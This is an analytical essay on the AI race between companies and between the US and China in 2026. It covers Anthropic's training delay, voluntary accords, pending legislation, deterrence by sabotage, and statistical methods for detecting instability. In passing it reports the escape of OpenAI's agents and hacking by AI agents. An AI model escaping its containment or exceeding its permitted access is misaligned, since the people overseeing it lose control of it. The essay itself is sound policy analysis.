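David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, saw a more selfish motive in the proposals. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes his charge that Amodei and Altman wanted to suspend competition law so they could "form a cartel", with evaluators to police their competitors. Sacks argued that the companies could slow down on their own, and that they already had reason to be careful because a major AI cyberattack would expose them to enormous legal claims. Karpf, by contrast, wants regulation, but does not think the company that is winning the race should decide how it works.

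Whether a limit protects the leaders depends on its design. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If both halve their speed, the rival needs six months to reach the leader's present position, so the lead lasts twice as long. If the limit applies only to models that advance the frontier, the rival can keep going at full speed until it catches up. Under either design, requiring expensive audits will burden small firms more than large ones.

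Amodei's essay partly supports the critics, because it presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. But a limit can still be useful when it serves the interests of those who set it. The southern railways' cartel served its members and also unified the gauge. Sacks proposes relying on liability. Lawsuits can compensate victims after an ordinary accident, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed much of the economy.

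### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The start would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). He said the delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Constantin (2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), the company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work and had begun working with embedded evaluators.

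Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up nearly half the lead. That sacrifice goes beyond anything in the September commitments. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much the delay will slow Anthropic, because a company that delays one stage of training may work faster on the next.

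Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. If a company finishes such a model every four months, a 14-day wait keeps each one out of that research for about 12 per cent of the time until its successor arrives, compared with 50 to 75 per cent under the proposed law. The 14-day wait delays a new model's work on its successor, but earlier models can continue that work in the meantime. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

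Within hours, OpenAI published two safety principles for the whole industry, the technology news site InfoQ (2026) reported. OpenAI did not match the six-week delay that day.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent, to $98.85, in early trading after the announcement, having fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that the market makes any restraint impossible. AI shares had fallen in September, when the proposal was for the whole industry to slow down. So far, leading companies have found it viable to hold back alone for weeks. None has tried to do so for many months, which would be much harder.

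### What is binding

The White House accord of 29 September is the broadest agreement among the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and sets no limit on the speed of AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the industry had accepted responsibility.

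In the United States, the binding rules for frontier AI come mainly from the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not limit how fast they advance. In September, the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws described recent hacking by AI agents as a "warning shot" (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

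Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as revised, sets no binding federal safety standards.
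- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm that their models cause to others unintentionally. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The last of these comes closest to Amodei's proposals, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, two years after Amodei warned of a danger that might be 6 to 12 months away. By then, the companies might be racing over something the drafters had not foreseen.

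When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

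| Measure | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | None | Training delayed until at least January |
| White House accord | None | Six companies have signed |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No treaty | Announced, with no agreed limits on AI |
| State laws | Binding on the developers they cover | California's is in force |
| Three proposals in Congress | Would bind developers if passed | None is law |

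The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would make a cascade less likely. But it cannot reveal how close a rival is to a breakthrough, and it does not stop either country from racing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect fear to restrain the two countries even without an agreement. The best-known case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction described earlier. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI work at Meta. In their account, a threatened state could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. They think this kind of deterrence already exists between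 the great powers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states make the arrangement steadier by spelling out how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also favours more openness about AI projects, which would reduce the risk of a state attacking one by mistake.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states could see enough of their rivals' AI work for deterrence to work. They can see data centres but not better algorithms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that spies raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time when it is and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. Only about 32 per cent of alarms would be correct. A state that acted on every alarm would usually attack a project that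 posed no immediate threat, and it would still miss one real threat in ten.

Sabotage may also only delay a developer, who can restore a corrupted training run from a copy or spread computing over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states might start a preventive war if they believed advanced AI would give its owner decisive power, particularly if the leader in the race could not credibly promise not to use it to dominate others.

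Defenders of deterrence by sabotage can reply that vague red lines have worked before, and that a project may not be worth starting if sabotage is merely likely. But an equilibrium of mutual sabotage could last for years and still produce repeated crises, with states sabotaging each other every few months. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium of a single round, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

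### Defence and mutual restraint

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, expects a calmer result. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he argues that advanced AI will make it possible to design and build complex systems very quickly. Rivals could then deploy defences on a huge scale and verify each other's systems, which would make existing weapons much less valuable. Drexler expects governments to keep competing for now and does not ask them to change course today. But as both sides' weapons kept improving, neither could be confident of winning a war, and he expects that uncertainty to become intolerable. Governments would then need plans prepared in advance to switch to cooperation before a crisis.

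The riskiest period is while the defences are being deployed. As with missile shields, if one side finished a year early, the other might fear an attack during that year. Drexler proposes coordinating and verifying the deployment, but this would require the two governments to trust each other most when they are most alarmed. He also acknowledges that a power confident of winning the race could provoke a pre-emptive strike.

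The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly think governments do not need to wait for new defences. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that independent auditors can verify limits on how companies develop and release frontier AI.

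The first claim is of little use unless the second holds, because, as in the RAND game, even a shared danger does not restrain a country that is sure its rival will accelerate. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) therefore proposes agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would give each side confidence that the other will hold back without requiring goodwill.

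Even a verifiable deal would leave open which country stays ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that fixes it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Amodei wants coordination on safety while the United States maintains its export controls, so his plan offers China no concession comparable to the promise about Pacific bases that Japan received in 1922. Threatening to restrict trade might persuade China to negotiate, or it might persuade China to finish building its own supply chain first.

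### Crises that multiply

The historian Niall Ferguson expects AI to contribute to the next major terrorist attack, financial crisis and pandemic, and perhaps to the next world war. In a June 2026 paper, he described two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers, limited only by money and physical resources. The escape of OpenAI's agents a few weeks later made his warning more credible, as did Anthropic's report in June that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

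The dangers Ferguson forecasts are plausible, but he does not say how often they will occur or how much AI will add to the risk of each. Financial crises and pandemics happened before AI, so another one would not confirm his forecast unless investigators could trace it to AI. The incidents so far have done little economic damage, and Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face case.

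The frequency of incidents may matter more. Ten weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure in July and the White House accord. If institutions took that long to produce even a voluntary response to each serious incident, and could handle only one at a time, they would fall behind when there were more than about five a year. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. These may be signs of repeated crises to come, or early problems that teach companies to contain their agents.

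### Which outcome the record fits

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that the race might settle, because the company gave up part of a short lead while its rivals were free to continue. The embedded evaluators also fit this outcome, since a lasting agreement would need something like them. But nobody has yet agreed to a speed limit that binds more than one company, so no regulated equilibrium exists. If OpenAI and Google continue at full speed until January, Anthropic's executives may decide that the company no longer leads and that its condition for delaying no longer holds.

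The evidence for a divided outcome is stronger between countries than between companies. American developers sign the same accord and discuss common standards, while Amodei's plan treats China as a separate and later problem. The earlier evidence on chips also supports a division between countries, but that division is incomplete, since China uses American hardware and models.

The July escape, the smaller incidents elsewhere and the slow progress of legislation are consistent with a pattern of rolling crises, but also with a race that is on its way to settling. In the nuclear arms race, the Berlin and Cuban crises came before the first agreements.

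Much of the remaining evidence fits all three outcomes. Rivals about to settle, hostile blocs and governments that expect repeated accidents would all open an incident channel. Companies would call for a joint slowdown whether they meant it, wanted to protect their lead or feared the next disaster. Conditional promises are equally ambiguous, because they hold as long as every rival keeps them but would give each company a reason to speed up as soon as one did not.

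## Measurements that could tell the outcomes apart

A quiet period is also consistent with every outcome. A race may be quiet because it has settled, because the rivals are between crises, or because they are near a threshold and no shock has yet pushed them over it. In many countries, violence comes in bursts that often last two to five months, with longer lulls between them, according to *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*. A few quiet months may therefore be a normal lull between crises.

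*Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2026) found that violent events cluster across decades in Chinese records that begin in 221 BC and in American records that begin in 1780. Clustering was weak or absent in the sparser European records. In the paper's model of how ruling ideas lose support, many small new opinions slowly weaken the dominant one during calm periods, until another suddenly replaces it.

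We can measure how quickly rivals recover from shocks, whether one crisis causes another, and how rivals behave when an agreement is under strain. We can learn more from these measurements than from counting recent crises.

### How quickly rivals recover

A system near a tipping point, where it would shift abruptly to a different state, often recovers more slowly from small shocks. Scientists call this critical slowing down. Similarly, a ball in a valley takes longer to roll back after a push as the valley becomes shallower. When recovery is slow, new shocks arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded, so fluctuations grow and each year's level becomes more like the last.

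Richardson's equations produce the same effect. Suppose two identical sides each have a restraint coefficient of 1, and their reaction coefficient k rises while their hostility falls just enough to keep each side's arms at 10. The table shows how the two sides' combined arms respond to random shocks of constant strength.

| k | Hostility | Each side's average level | Time for half of a shock to fade | Correlation from one year to the next | Size of fluctuations (first row = 1) |
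|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 1.4 years | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 6.9 years | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 10 | 69 years | 0.99 | 7.1 |

An observer could not use the average level alone to tell these races apart, even though the last is close to the point where nothing would bring the two sides back.

The best test on a real society concerns the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used tree rings to count how many trees builders felled each year over eight centuries. For decades before four of the five social transformations in that time, the yearly counts fluctuated more and more, and each year's count became more like the last. In randomised data, such a consistent rise in year-to-year correlation would appear only about four times in 1,000. The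 pattern did not appear before the last transformation, when the climate worsened sharply and the whole farming population left. Poor harvests alone do not explain the transformations, since some equally poor harvests passed without one.

Such tests are rare in the social sciences, as *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* notes, and the evidence on wars is weaker. In a preliminary analysis, *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022) found no slowing in the five European great powers' recovery from disputes in the decades before 1914. The political scientist Manus Midlarsky did find that disputes accumulated before the war, but his work included smaller states.

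The 2022 study's model suggests why there might have been no warning. With the alliances and rivalries of 1913, and an assumed strength for the pressure to take sides, peace and general war were both stable in the model. Its measure of how sharply the alliances divided Europe was 6.0, and it would have had to reach 8.3 for peace to collapse without a large shock. A big enough crisis could still start a war while Europe was recovering normally from small ones.

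News reports may also contain a signal. In *Saving Human Lives* (2014), the estimated chance of a war between states within three months rose when the amount of conflict news jumped from one week to the next and when it had varied more over the past year. A system that is slowing down should fluctuate more, but journalists also write more when governments are already threatening each other.

### False alarms and missing alarms

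Researchers often test warning signals on systems they know collapsed, which can make the signals look better than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. Conditions never changed, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 of 1,000 populations collapsed by chance. Many of these showed growing fluctuations and stronger correlations beforehand. A population reaches the threshold by chance only through a quick run of bad luck, which looks much like slow recovery. A stricter method that looked for the specific pattern of an approaching tipping point gave no false alarms in the 266 cases.

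Historians who look for warnings only before known wars risk the same mistake. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rivalries end in war, and fluctuations grew before 16 of the wars but also in 196 of the peaceful rivalries. A study of the wars alone would find the signal in 80 per cent of cases, but a government that saw the signal would face only an 8 per cent chance of war. The Pueblo study has a similar problem. All of its periods ended in a transformation, while the randomised data did not have to, so the true odds of a chance result are probably higher than four in 1,000.

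The signal can also come too late if observers measure the wrong quantity. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) show in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* that unrelated fluctuations can hide the warning until the threshold is very near. In their basic model, the variance of the relevant part of the system is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the remaining distance to the threshold. If observers measure only that part, they see its variance reach 50 per cent above the starting level when 44 per cent of the distance remains. If the measurement also includes unrelated fluctuations whose variance is nine times as large at the start, the total variance does not rise by 50 per cent until only 3 per cent of the distance remains. Similarly, in Richardson's model with delays, adding up both sides' arms can hide growing swings in one side's lead over the other.

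Some systems recover faster before a shift. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes cases where the valley becomes narrower and steeper, so fluctuations shrink. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) concludes that some sudden shifts occur without slowing down, and that slowing down can occur without a sudden shift. Slow recovery is therefore a reason to worry, but quick recovery from small shocks is weak evidence that rivals could withstand a large one.

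### Whether one crisis causes another

The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further crises that one crisis directly causes. Those crises cause n² more, which cause n³ more, so a single unprompted crisis leads on average to a total of

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

A chain averages 2 crises in total when the ratio n is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.9. At 1, every chain eventually ends but the average total is infinite, and above 1 some chains may never end. Below 1, n is also the share of all crises that earlier ones caused, as long as unprompted crises occur at a constant rate.

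Researchers can estimate n from the dates of events by using a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of others. In its simplest form, the rate of events at time t is

μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate of unprompted events, the sum covers all earlier events (at times tᵢ), and β sets how quickly their influence fades. Suppose μ is 2 crises a year, n is 0.5 and β is 4 a year. A crisis after a long calm raises the rate from 2 to 4 a year. Three months later the rate is down to about 2.7, and after a year it is almost back to 2. The long-run rate averages 4 crises a year, half of them unprompted. To fit the model, researchers choose the values of μ, n and β that make the observed dates most likely.

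Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted it to 24 million price changes in the E-mini futures at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. Their estimate of n rose from about 0.3 in 1998–2000 to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007, as automated trading spread. During the flash crash it reached 0.95. Nine days earlier, prices had fallen by a similar amount after a downgrade of Greek debt, but n had stayed in its normal range. The method therefore distinguished a self-reinforcing fall from one caused by outside news. On the day of the flash crash, the estimate was already unusually high by 2.30 p.m. However, a single crash examined afterwards cannot show how often such readings are false alarms.

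Other researchers disputed the rise. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud used a model in which the influence of old events fades more slowly, and concluded that n had been close to 1 all along. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) supported them with a simpler estimate. Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) that several biases could produce an estimate near 1. They showed that the method can give an n of about 1 when the true value is 0, if events never cause one another but their background rate changes from time to time.

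A changing background rate can look like contagion. When unrelated crises arrive at a constant rate, the variance of the yearly count equals its average. Contagion clusters crises, and over long enough periods it makes the variance 1/(1 − n)² times the average. Now suppose that crises never cause one another, but that half of all years are calm, with 1 crisis expected, and half are tense, with 9. The average is 5 and the variance is 21, or 4.2 times as much, so we would estimate n at about 0.51. If calm and tense periods each last for decades and we count crises by decade, the estimate rises to 0.83.

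Shorter periods reduce this error because the background rate has less time to change. Filimonov and Sornette used windows of 10 to 30 minutes for this reason, but short windows leave out the influence of earlier events and so tend to make n too low. Another solution is to let the background rate vary in the model. When *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) did so, the estimates of n for two trading sessions fell from 0.89 to 0.54 and from 0.84 to 0.47. At 0.89, each unprompted event would lead to a total of about nine events, counting itself, compared with about two at 0.54. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review, credits Filimonov and Sornette with a useful way to study how far markets drive themselves, whichever estimate turns out to be best.

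If researchers cannot agree on n for a market with millions of recorded events, they will not get a reliable figure from the dates of a few dozen international crises. A new leader or a recession could make a whole decade tense without any crisis causing another. Information besides dates can help. *Discovering the mesoscale for chains of conflict* (Kushwaha and Lee, 2023) used the places and dates of armed clashes to find chains of related events. The chains became visible at scales of a week to a few months and tens to hundreds of kilometres, and matched mechanisms that field researchers had described. But a drought could also start fighting in one district and then the next without either outbreak causing the other.

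The shape of a burst may also indicate its cause, as *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026) proposes for news coverage. A burst set off by an outside event should jump at once and then fade, whereas one that feeds on itself should build up first. Jochim and Bornholdt found that the number of violent events rises faster and faster before a peak, which could mean that the violence feeds on itself or that tension is growing steadily.

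When there are few crises, investigating each one may be better. If investigators traced 12 of 30 crises to earlier ones, the ratio n would be about 0.4, with a plausible range of roughly 0.25 to 0.6. That range is wide, but it would rule out 0.9. A tense decade could not produce this result unless the investigators mistook one crisis for the cause of another.

### What rivals do under strain

If inspectors report no violations of an agreement, either the members are complying or the inspectors are missing violations. One way to find out is to plant some violations and count how many the inspectors find. If they find 15 of 20, their detection rate is about 75 per cent, so if they also find 6 real violations, there were probably about 8. In the first section's example, the agreement to test products thoroughly held only if inspectors caught more than a third of the cheats, so a 75 per cent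 detection rate would be ample.

Detection is useful only if somebody responds. After each violation, observers should record how long the other members took to act, what they gave up to do so, and whether the violator returned to the limit. A protest that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of commitment, because a government might protest even after deciding to abandon the agreement.

Limits must also survive a change of leader. The Washington naval limits did not outlast a shift of influence in Tokyo, and the American reporting rules for AI developers did not outlast a change of president. Only a long record of survival is strong evidence that limits are durable, since an agreement with a 63 per cent chance of failing at each handover would still survive three in a row one time in twenty. A handover to a leader who campaigned against the limits is a harder test than several to leaders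 who supported them.

Researchers also need to know whether an actor can slow down without losing its place. A company that chooses to pause has probably judged that it can do so safely, so its survival is weak evidence about other companies. Delays that nobody chose, such as those after a fire at a data centre, are better evidence. Researchers could compare the delayed company's customers, staff and technical position a year later with those of similar companies that had no delay. They should also check whether its rivals slowed down, after allowing for the detection lag, because rivals have reason to do so in a pacing equilibrium but not in a racing one.

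### What each outcome predicts

The table brings these measurements together. It includes a stable race without limits, which could be mistaken for a regulated one.

| Outcome | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated equilibrium | Rivals return to the agreed limits after a shock, answer violations and keep the limits under new leaders | Rivals know of a serious violation and do nothing, or recovery takes longer after each shock |
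| Stable race without limits | Rivals return to their earlier pace after a shock, and any that slows alone loses ground | Several actors slow down for a year or more and keep their places |
| Fragmented outcome | Suppliers and standards stay separate even after governments lift restrictions | Buyers return to foreign suppliers soon after restrictions end |
| Rolling crises | New crises keep starting before rivals have recovered from earlier ones | For years, rivals recover fully between crises although the race has not slowed |

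A field can fit more than one row, since two blocs with separate suppliers might also have repeated crises. Researchers could measure the division with the fragmentation index from Jochim and Bornholdt's model, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If two chip suppliers each have half of the world market, the index for the world is 2. The index within each country is also 2 if both countries buy equally from both suppliers, but it is 1 if each country buys only from its own supplier.

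Rolling crises can have different causes, which call for different remedies. If the cause is contagion, investigators should be able to trace many crises to earlier ones. If it is overload, they will trace few, but each crisis will take longer to resolve when others are open. If it is late correction, crises should recur at regular intervals. In Richardson's model with delays, rivals at a critical delay of two years would swing back and forth about every eight years.

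### The data on AI

Most of these measurements do not yet exist for AI. Companies disclose some incidents, the AI Incident Database collects others from press reports, and California requires large developers to report serious ones. These records show that something went wrong, but they rarely show how long recovery took or whether an earlier incident was the cause.

| Question | What exists | What is missing | Who could collect it |
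|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly do companies recover? | Companies' accounts of some serious incidents | Dates of detection, containment and repair, including for minor incidents | Evaluators inside the companies |
| Do incidents cause one another? | Press reports and reports to state officials | The cause of each incident, the model involved, and near misses | An independent investigator with access to company records |
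| Does anyone enforce the limits? | Published policies and promises | How many planted violations evaluators find, and how companies respond | Evaluators, with state regulators checking their work |
| Can a company slow down? | Announced delays, release dates and share prices | The pace of internal research before and after a delay | Evaluators and company auditors |
| Are the blocs separating? | Chip makers' sales figures and export rules | Chips that companies use through other countries, and how far they train models on rivals' outputs | Export officials, cloud companies and model developers |

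New reporting rules can create a false sign of contagion. Suppose 10 incidents happen every year, and a law raises the share that companies report from 10 to 90 per cent. The record then jumps from 1 incident a year to 9, the same change as from calm to tense years in the earlier example. Shared flaws can also be mistaken for contagion, since an attack that works on one model can work on others with a similar design, as Kolt and colleagues point out. Reports should therefore identify the flaw as well as the company.

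Serious incidents are also too rare to give quick answers. The study of rivals described earlier needed about 65 independent crises to detect a doubling of the hazard rate. At five serious AI incidents a year, collecting that many would take 13 years. If companies also reported minor incidents and near misses, at perhaps 50 a year, it would take about 16 months. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses in American aviation, and a similar body could do so for AI. But minor incidents may have different causes from serious ones, so findings about minor incidents might not apply to serious ones.

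*Monitoring resilience in bursts* (Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues, 2024) shows that brief, intensive periods of data collection can often reveal a change in how well a system recovers. Evaluators could therefore time every failure and repair for a month, twice a year, instead of continuously. They would need complete records for those months, because missing data and extreme values distort measures of how much recovery has slowed (*Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators*). The United States and China could likewise send each other test messages on their incident channel and time the replies.

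Governments would also need to decide in advance which results would make them act. Kolt and colleagues note that it is unclear what information would lead the European Union to add an AI system to the high-risk list in its AI Act. If rivals wait until after an incident to decide what the data mean, each can choose the interpretation that lets it keep going.
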